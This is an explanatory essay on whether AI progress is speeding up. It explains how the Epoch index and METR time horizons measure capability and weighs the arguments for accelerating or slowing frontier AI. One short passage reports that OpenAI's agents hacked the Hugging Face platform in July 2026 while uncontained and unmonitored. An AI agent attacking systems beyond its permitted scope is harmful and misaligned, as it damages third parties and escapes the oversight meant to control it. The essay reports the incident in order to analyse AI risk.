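# Is AI progress accelerating or decelerating, and what do trends and incidents tell us about risk?

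## What it means for AI progress to speed up or slow down

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing software, proving theorems or answering questions. Most current debate concerns large models, programs that get their abilities from training on huge amounts of text and other data instead of from rules written by programmers. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable ones, called frontier models. Researchers track improvement from one generation to the next by scoring models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems.

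Hardly anyone disputes that the scores are rising. People use the word "acceleration" when debating both the factual question of whether capability is rising faster than before and the policy question of whether it should. An accelerationist holds that AI should develop faster, or at least that policy should not slow it. A decelerationist holds that developers of the most capable AI should slow down, pause or stop. Neither position implies a view on whether progress is in fact speeding up.

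### Fact and policy

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI, and that companies must improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). The speed-up alone does not imply that companies should slow down. Amodei's argument also depends on the premise that, unchecked, the speed-up could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. Someone who gave more weight to the benefits could take the same speed-up as a reason to press on.

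David Sacks, as White House adviser on AI, took the opposite view. In a post reprinted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he argued that the predicted "rapid take-off", with one model improving itself and leaving the rest behind, had not happened. The leading models had similar scores, and their makers kept overtaking one another. He added that this could change, as Axios reported in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). Progress could still be speeding up more mildly without such a take-off, and the post itself describes strong improvement. Bove (2026), in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*, reported his warning that the country might lose the lead because of its gloom about AI.

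| | Development should go faster, or policy should not slow it | Development should slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Progress is speeding up** | Possible reasoning: the gains in medicine and wealth come sooner, and a country that holds back loses its lead | Amodei: the speed-up could outrun control |
| **Progress is not speeding up, or at least not running away** | Sacks: no take-off has happened, and pessimism could lose the race | Possible reasoning: even a steady climb reaches dangerous capability before the safeguards are ready |

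The two unnamed cells are as coherent as the others. The factual half of a position also doesn't determine the policy half. In *Common AI Narratives are Wrong*, for example, Naam calls himself an AI optimist and thinks fast recursive improvement (AI building better AI, which then does the same) is unlikely. This forecast contains no policy recommendation.

Slowing AI progress is also different from stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but still wants developers to slow down. These positions are compatible if we distinguish the level of AI capability from how fast it is increasing.

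### Level, pace and change of pace

The level, *L*(*t*), is how capable the best models are at time *t*, on some stated measure. The pace of progress, d*L*/d*t*, is how fast the level rises. Progress accelerates when the pace increases (d²*L*/d*t*² > 0) and decelerates when it decreases (d²*L*/d*t*² < 0). During a deceleration, the level keeps rising, but more and more slowly.

Measuring a level takes one reading, measuring a pace takes two, and measuring a change of pace takes at least three, so the error grows at each step. If readings are taken a year apart and each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the gain over one year has an error of √2 × 2, or about 2.8 points. The difference between one year's gain and the next has an error of √6 × 2, or about 4.9 points. If the yearly gain rose from 10 points to 13, that 3-point increase would be smaller than the error,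 although the total rise of 23 points over the two years would be clear.

### Four shapes of growth

Four curves cover most of what people mean when they talk about the course of AI progress.

- Linear growth adds a fixed amount each year: *L* = *a* + *bt*.
- Exponential growth multiplies by a fixed factor, and so doubles every *d* years: *L* = *a* × 2^(*t*/*d*).
- In faster-than-exponential (or superexponential) growth the doubling time itself shrinks. One version is *L* = *a* × 2^(*bt* + *ct*²), with *c* above zero. A more extreme one, the hyperbola *L* = *a*/(1 − *t*/*T*), reaches infinity at the date *T*.
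- Logistic growth traces an S and flattens out below a ceiling *K*: *L* = *K*/(1 + *A* × e^(−*rt*)).

In the table all four start at 1 and reach 2 after a year.

| Shape | Example | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + *t* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Exponential | 2^*t* | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Faster than exponential | 2^(0.5*t* + 0.5*t*²) | 1 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
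| Logistic, ceiling 10 | 10/(1 + 9 × 2.25^(−*t*)) | 1 | 2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 7.4 | 8.7 |

The linear curve rises at a constant pace. The exponential keeps accelerating, since each year's gain is twice the last. The logistic curve accelerates until it reaches half its ceiling, here after about 2.7 years, and then decelerates. In its first year or two, it is hard to tell from the others.

An ordinary chart gives equal height to equal amounts, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 101 to 102. A logarithmic chart gives equal height to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 100 to 200. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, because taking the logarithm of the exponential formula gives log *L* = log *a* + (*t*/*d*) × log 2, which is linear in *t*. The slope depends only on the doubling time, *d*. A curve that bends upward on a logarithmic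 chart is growing faster than exponentially.

The word "linear" causes confusion because it can mean a constant gain or a constant percentage gain, depending on the chart the speaker has in mind. "Acceleration" is ambiguous for the same reason. Some people call any exponential growth an acceleration, while others use the word only when the line on a logarithmic chart gets steeper. That steepening can be hard to see. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies looks pretty straight on a logarithmic chart, but growth in his year-by-year figures rises from 3.2 times in 2024 to 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in the first part of 2026.

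### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark wears out. Once models score near 100% on it, it no longer separates a good model from a better one, and a test on which every model scores near zero separates nothing either. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, therefore joins many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from a paper by its staff and Google DeepMind researchers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that one number describes each model and that two describe each benchmark:

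score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

Ho and colleagues estimated these numbers from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They started every capability and difficulty at zero, then used least squares to adjust them all together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. Overlap between benchmarks makes a single scale possible. In Epoch AI's data, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 92% on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, and 1% on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. GPT-5 scored 87% on the mock AIME and 25% on the much harder FrontierMath. The mock AIME links the easy test to the hard one,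 so both models can be placed on the same scale even though no single test compares them well.

The fit does not determine the scale's zero or unit. For example, adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score. Epoch AI sets both by convention, giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, GPT-5 is not "15% more capable", just as 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. But differences between scores are meaningful, because the formula rearranges to score/(1 − score) = e^(α(*C* − *D*)). On a given benchmark, a 10-point gain therefore multiplies the odds of success by the same factor whether it is from 100 to 110 or from 140 to 150. The index does not measure whether those gains matter equally to a user or an employer.

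Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption that one number can capture a model's ability is false, though it predicts most benchmark scores fairly well. Claude models score higher than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, so the choice of tests affects a model's score on the index. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, the AECI, which also covers its unreleased models. Todd's best guess is that it includes more programming and multi-step tasks than Epoch AI's version. The same model can then look ahead of trend on one index and on trend on the other. Developers can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks, which raises its score above its real ability. Old scores also shift a little whenever Epoch AI refits the whole set with new data.

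### How METR's time horizon works

The other main yardstick comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR measures how long a task a model can manage, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs for it.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues at METR (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine-learning research. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a trading simulation run 30 times faster on a graphics chip takes eight hours. The researchers timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks and defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful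 times. They estimated the length of 21 tasks. Each model tried every task about eight times, and the researchers marked each try as a success or a failure.

For each model the researchers fitted a curve that falls as tasks get longer:

probability of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human. Fitting the curve gives *h* and β, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives 80%. Since σ(1.39) is about 0.8, that length is *h* × e^(−1.39/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so a model with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes would have an 80% horizon of around 20 minutes. Both horizons come from one curve with two parameters,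 and METR (2026) warns against treating them as independent measurements.

To measure the pace of progress, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The line's slope gives a doubling time, which was about seven months for 2019 to 2025. A doubling time of *d* months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) a year. Seven months gives a factor of about 3.3, and halving that time to three and a half months gives nearly 11. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the newer data, rightly calls such a change twice as fast "in log space", but the yearly growth factor more than triples.

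The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, and AI agents that succeed usually finish several times faster. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model can do half of all two-hour jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are a better guide to how long a newcomer would take than an insider. On some of METR's own programming jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Horizons can be very different outside software, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight.

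The error bars on a single model's time horizon are wide. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa and colleagues still trust the slope of the trend more than any one point on it, because models largely share the same errors. The noise calculation above assumed the errors were independent. If the suite contains tasks that are easy for their length, every model's horizon will be overestimated by a similar factor, and the slope will barely change.

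Even so, the slope of the trend does not show what kind of curve it follows. METR chose an exponential because it fitted the data for models up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve did, and because there was no slowdown from which to estimate the ceiling of an S-shaped curve. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis of later data, finds that exponential, faster-than-exponential and S-shaped curves fit about equally well. The reanalysis calls its exponential model "linear" because an exponential is a straight line on the logarithmic scale it uses.

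### The same models on three scales

The two formulas are nearly the same, except that METR's has log *h* where the ECI's has capability, and log *t* where the ECI's has difficulty. A steady climb in the index should therefore go with a steady climb in the *logarithm* of the horizon. Ho and colleagues found roughly this relationship, with their capability score accounting for 85% of the variation in log horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, its rule of thumb was that 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon.

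An imaginary series of models gains exactly 10 points a year, and the first model has a horizon of 10 minutes. The last column adds a single benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2 per point.

| Year | ECI | Gain | 50% horizon | Gain | Benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | | 10 min | | 5% | |
| 1 | 140 | 10 | 40 min | 30 min | 27% | 22 points |
| 2 | 150 | 10 | 160 min | 120 min | 73% | 46 points |
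| 3 | 160 | 10 | 640 min | 480 min | 95% | 22 points |

On the index, progress is steady. In minutes it accelerates sharply, and on the benchmark it speeds up and then slows down. The models are the same throughout, and none of the three descriptions is wrong. With the real trend the effect is stronger: Ho and colleagues put the frontier's gain at 0.55 of their original units a year, which their conversion formula turns into a horizon 7.6 times longer each year, or a doubling about every four months. (Their main text says five; the formula gives four.)

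The claim that AI is accelerating is therefore unclear until it specifies a measure. It is more informative to ask whether the slope has changed on a scale where past progress was linear. If the index began to climb faster, the horizon would, under this conversion, grow faster than its earlier exponential trend, and the choice of units could not account for the change.

### What progress is made of

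AI progress depends on four inputs. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithms are the training methods, and better ones produce more capability from the same compute. Data includes text and problems with checkable answers, which a model can practise on by trial and error. Research labour is the work, done by people and increasingly by AI systems, of improving the other three.

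Ho and colleagues separate the first two with the equation *C* = *k* × log *F* + *b*, where *F* is training compute and *b* is the quality of the method. They estimate *k* by comparing models of different sizes that share one recipe, then calculate how *b* has risen over time. They estimate that better methods alone add about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the total. This is equivalent to needing about one-sixth as much compute each year for the same result. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no saving to a fifty-fold saving. Because a recipe includes its data, *b* also includes improvements in data.

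Because of the logarithm in that equation, steady progress on the index requires compute to *multiply* by the same factor every year. If companies instead added a fixed number of computers each year, compute would still grow but progress would slow, unless better methods made up the difference.

Progress does not rise in proportion to research labour either, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Todd estimates that making researchers 1.6 times as productive makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Reports that AI has made programmers or scientists much faster are therefore evidence about one input to progress, and the pace of capability gains should increase by less.

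## The case for developing AI faster

By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. The Indian Express reported that President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. Trump said that whoever wins with AI wins, and called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed "as fast as we can"* reports that Huang also said speed should not mean releasing unsafe products.

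The position predates this dispute. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on social media in 2022. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, held that the growth of intelligence and energy use is a natural process that people should help along. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought a similar outlook to a wider public in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he wrote, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." Officials and executives who argue for faster development today draw much more on that claim than on Verdon's physics.

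### The cost of delay

Trump makes the case in terms of money, while Andreessen makes it in terms of lives. The Daily Beast's *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to 'Foolish' Leaders* reported that, days after the November 2026 midterms, in which some winning Democrats had campaigned against new data centres, Trump declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his name for AI, and said that only foolish leaders would refuse the riches. The two arguments lead to different conclusions once one allows for some chance of catastrophe.

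The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run a technology that makes people richer but might kill everyone. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, and each year carries a probability δ of extinction. After *T* years consumption has multiplied by e^(*gT*), and the chance that anyone is alive to enjoy it is e^(−δ*T*). Society does best to stop when

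*v*(*c*) = *g*/δ

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, counted in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is roughly 6. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year and the extinction risk is 1% a year. Another year of AI then costs 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, and brings 10%. Society should carry on. But richer people value their lives more, and when *v* reaches 10 the gain no longer covers the cost.

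How soon that happens depends on a parameter, γ, that measures how fast the value of extra income falls as income rises. When someone's income doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

| γ | Best time to run the AI | Consumption multiplies by | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 | 33% |
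| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, another year brings a loss of 12% and a gain of 10%, so society should switch the AI off at once whatever γ is. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up", but they matter because the recommended time before switching off ranges from forty years to zero across risk levels that nobody can rule out. If the risk is nil, society never has a reason to stop under the formula. Huang's view is close to this, and he told CBS that the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero, according to Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*.

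When γ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling that no amount of money can lift. With γ at 2, Jones's numbers put an average American life today at 6 on a scale that ends at 7. For infinite wealth, someone whose income would otherwise stay flat should accept at most a 1-in-7 risk of death. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver part of the gain anyway, and in a second version of the model, with a single one-time gamble, this halves the acceptable risk to about 7%. But if AI also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, the acceptable risk jumps to 30%. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do. So the argument from riches is weak for a country that is already rich, unless the risk is close to nil. The argument from lives is much stronger. (Jones notes that poorer people, who have more to gain from each extra dollar, would be readier to gamble.)

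*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) bases its argument only on how long people would live. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than people, could end ageing. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, but would have about 1,400 if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence now rather than never therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any *x* below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, *x* would have to be below 33%.

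The 97% figure is easy to misread, because nobody has to choose between now and never. Bostrom's next model lets society wait while safety research brings the risk down. Take a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year cuts it by 2 percentage points. In that year, though, about 2.5% of people die of other causes, and each of them had an 80% chance of surviving the launch, which costs another 2 points. The two nearly cancel, so the best wait is only about eight months. From a 50% risk, the first year saves 5 points and costs little more than 1, and the best wait is over nine years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits, with and without a discount rate of 3% a year on the future:

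| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | Same, future discounted | Risk falls 10% a year | Same, future discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | none | none |
| 20% | none | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 29 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 76 years | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |

Discounting matters most where safety work is slow, because it shrinks the value of centuries of extra life but barely reduces the weight of dying soon. If the risk is 50% and safety work makes no progress, discounting changes the best choice from "launch now" to "never launch". A better life after the launch favors launching earlier. If life becomes twice as good, the 29-year wait in the table disappears.

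Bostrom favours moving quickly to the capability and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers learn most about a system's safety once they can study the system itself. He also says that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

The main objection is that Bostrom counts only people who already exist. If future generations count too, extinction would prevent all of their lives, and he argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* accelerationist and calls that position "abhorrent". In the paper's LessWrong discussion, a critic predicted that people would quote it as loose support for going faster. Someone, apparently Bostrom, replied that concern for existing people is one part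 of a plausible ethics, not the view he would endorse overall.

However, counting future people can also favour taking more risk. When Jones gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3% if AI brings only infinite wealth, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI also halves the death rate, because later generations live longer too. Jones assumes a choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it, but accepts that waiting may be better if the risk can be reduced. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to allow for this, and with its corrected code, a pause is the best choice in some cases. The benefits lost through delay are therefore a far stronger argument against a permanent ban than against a wait of a year or two that makes AI safer.

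### The race with China

Rivalry with China has been the US administration's most consistent reason for developing AI quickly. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The administration's AI plan of July 2025 was titled *Winning the Race*. That year, Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start Leading the Future, a political fund, with more than $100 million. The fund opposes rules that it thinks would help China take the lead. Garekar (2026) writes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump's circle regards AI as a contest that America must win and dismisses safety worries as overblown or self-serving.

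The argument is that the country that leads in AI will have a lasting military and economic advantage, and that China would not slow down if America did. Both claims are plausible, but they are reasons for America to stay ahead, which does not necessarily require it to move faster. America can also keep its lead by holding China back, and it is already trying to do so. In November 2026 the Commerce Department required data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries to get a licence before exporting advanced AI chips to customers there. Days later, at a summit in Shenzhen, Trump told foreign leaders that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reported. A joint slowdown would also preserve America's lead. And a country would not benefit from coming first if it could not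 control the AI it had built.

Accelerationists reply that nobody could enforce a joint slowdown. Bostrom describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, and warns of secret programmes and quarrels over who broke the deal. He still thinks a limited version might work, in which both countries suspend their largest training runs for a fixed time and inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle. Even Huang says that the United States "absolutely must" work with China, because the technology will be "powerful and potentially dangerous", according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Says US 'Absolutely Must' Work With China*. The race is a strong argument against a long American pause while China continues. It is a much weaker argument against a pause shorter than America's lead, although Bostrom puts any one developer's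 lead over its rivals at a few months.

### Who gains power from limits

Some accelerationists are motivated more by fear of restrictions on AI than by a desire for speed. In the same Paris speech, Vance said that when a large company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules serve the public or the company. Sacks went further in October 2025, accusing Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it used fear to obtain rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Huang also suspects that people who want a slowdown have "ulterior reasons", according to *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026). But Nvidia earns more when companies build AI faster, so questioning motives does little to support either side's case.

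Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the same case for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In a 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he argued that openness keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. Advocates of open models add that a licensing system would hurt universities and start-ups first. Bostrom raises a different danger, from the state. He notes that a pause that exempted national security would move the work into the military, with less oversight and a greater risk of a coup, and that policing a strict global ban might require a powerful system of surveillance and control.

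But a race without limits also concentrates power, because only a handful of companies can pay for the largest training runs. Open weights reduce this concentration, but nobody can recall a published model, and users can strip out its safeguards. Defenders of openness answer that outsiders can also study such a model and use it to protect themselves. Zuckerberg himself conceded that openness has limits when he wrote in 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Openness and speed are separate choices. A government could limit only the largest training runs and leave smaller developers alone, which would slow frontier development and spread power more widely.

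### Learning from use

Asked about regulation, Huang also said that Germany should develop the technology first and regulate when concrete problems appear, according to the German agency report *Nvidia-Chef Huang nennt KI-Warnungen lächerlich* (2026). On this view, nobody can foresee how a new system will fail, so engineers make it safe by finding its faults through use and fixing each one while it is small. But he also said in Berlin in October 2026, "If you know that you are causing harm, you must stop at once", as La Gazette France's *Dangers de l'IA* reported in French.

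This works when failures are visible, limited and reversible. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Huang called the attack "unacceptable" and said that the agents had been neither contained nor monitored. An accelerationist can fairly answer that the method worked, because the attack was not catastrophic, everyone learned that containment was poor, and Nvidia now sells a product for confining agents that go wrong.

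A run of small failures is weak evidence about the risk of a rare large one, though. Bostrom's model includes a safety test that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk of catastrophe. If that risk stayed at 20%, the system would pass three tests in a row about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). At 10%, it would do so 73% of the time. Three passes would therefore barely help distinguish a 20% risk from a 10% risk, and that difference is enormous when the catastrophe would kill everyone. Learning by use is a good reason to release systems whose worst failure people can survive, but it gives no assurance that other systems are safe.

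### Stored-up compute

If governments forbid the training of larger models while factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving their methods, developers can train a model far beyond the last one as soon as the ban ends. This stored-up potential is called an overhang. Bostrom warns that the sudden advance could be more dangerous than steady progress, since people would have had no chance to adjust to the models in between. In an extreme case, the ban lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, where no government could control them.

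The size of the jump would depend on what the ban covers. Suppose AI capability rises 10 points a year on an imaginary index, 5 from more compute and 5 from better methods. After a two-year ban on training alone, the next model would be 20 points better than the last. If the ban also stopped work on methods, and lower sales halved the contribution from compute, the next model would be only 5 points better. In both cases, AI would end up no more capable than it would have been without the ban. The overhang would make the improvement more sudden, but safety researchers would still get two extra years.

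Anthropic's recent delay fits the weaker version. The company put off training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, and Amodei acknowledged that continued smaller-scale research would make up some, but by no means all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Accelerationists can reply that the main problem is suddenness, because institutions adapt through practice. A planner could address this by lifting the ban in stages and limiting the size of each step, provided that governments could still enforce the limits when every developer wanted to catch up.

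### Those who expect slow change

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject a slowdown but do not call for faster development. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which changed the economy profoundly but over decades, because factories had to reorganise before they gained much from it. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products and from the adoption of those products, which they expect to be slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They see little need for emergency measures to slow AI, but they support policies such as incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

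Their view also weakens the cost-of-delay argument. If hospitals take ten years to absorb a new tool, a one-year delay to the next model may postpone the benefit by much less than a year. Mother Jones reported in November 2026 that other critics doubt a runaway take-off because the vast sums of money and computing power behind recent gains may not keep growing, and because of the gap between simulated tests and real work. METR found that month that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is evidence against slow progress in capability but not against slow adoption.

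### What the case needs to be true

| Argument | Factual beliefs it needs |
|---|---|
| Wealth | The risk of catastrophe is close to nil, or extra income keeps much of its value as people get richer |
| Lives | AI will soon cut death rates by a lot, and waiting would not make it much safer |
| China | China would not slow down too, and losing the lead is worse than the added risk of going fast |
| Power | Limits would favour the largest companies, or the state, more than the cost of training already does |
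| Learning from use | Failures show up while they are still small enough to fix |
| Stored-up compute | Chips and methods would keep improving during a pause, and one large jump is more dangerous than several small ones |

Some of these beliefs are in tension. The arguments about saving lives and competing with China are strongest if AI becomes powerful enough to end ageing or decide a contest between great powers, but learning from use is safest if AI stays weak enough that people can recover from its worst mistake. An accelerationist who relies on all three arguments has to explain why AI that powerful could not also fail on the same scale.

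## The case for slowing AI development

Many people who want AI to develop more slowly agree with accelerationists about its benefits. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He still wants slower progress because he doubts that efforts to prevent harm can keep up with the current pace.

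### Safeguards take calendar time

More money speeds up the development of safeguards only up to a point. Researchers have to find out how a model fails, try a remedy and check whether it holds. Companies then have to install it, and legislatures have to pass any law requiring them to. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He notes that over four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

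Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months to build and engineers design it for the models available when they start. At the old pace of progress, models are a year more advanced by the time it is finished. If the pace doubles, they advance by what used to take two years. Suppose also that models become dangerous after three more years of progress at the old pace, and that engineers must build safeguards one at a time because each builds on the last. Doubling the pace then cuts the time available from three years to 18 months, so engineers can finish only one safeguard instead of three before models become dangerous.

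| | Old pace | Double pace | Double pace, with AI helping on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to build one safeguard | 12 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| Progress in that time, in old-pace years | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Time until models become dangerous | 36 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Safeguards finished by then | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The last column accounts for the objection that AI also speeds up safety work. In this example, AI halves the six-month research phase but not the six months of trials, installation and rule-making that follow, so it offsets only part of the effect of faster AI progress. To offset all of it, AI would have to halve every stage, including those that depend on legislatures and customers. Engineers can also design for future models, but then they have to forecast what those models will do, and when progress is twice as fast, they have to forecast twice as large a gain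 in capability.

Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment, meaning how well AI systems pursue what people intend. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him calling current models an almost endless gold mine of insight into what can go wrong. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, argues that time gained later is worth even more, because more capable AI could do much of the safety research and haste is most dangerous then.

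### From pacing to prohibition

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted by the blogger Reece, 2026). They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools for pacing, which they think the world lacks (Fortune, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the petition asks for preparation, so people could sign it without thinking that AI should slow down now (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

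Amodei's September essay went further, proposing that each frontier company give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access so that they could check whether it follows its own safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, which would require an exemption from competition law. Governments would also negotiate with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four possible levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

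In the second part, on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), it would require companies to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally, and to let the evaluators in. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

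OpenAI's leaders prefer limits tied to capability. On 22 November, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to cross common limits until people can better monitor AI behaviour, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. Eight days later, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for an adjustable limit on how far superintelligence exceeds people. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

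The AI Futures Project worked out several ways for the US government to slow its companies:

- It could pause frontier training for a time, by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers.
- It could reserve at least 70% of that power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the safety research. A company that used this share to improve its models would then pay the whole cost and hand the results to its rivals.
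- It could let companies use AI in AI research only if the model had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months.
- It could cap the risk itself, as outside assessors estimate it.

By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expected AI that outperforms human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) called for an industry-wide pause, ideally followed by an international agreement.

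Other campaigners want a ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe. Over 50,000 people had signed the statement when the Center for AI Safety described it in a newsletter. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied the problem since the 2000s, wants a treaty to halt work towards superintelligence, because its researchers expect that building it with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

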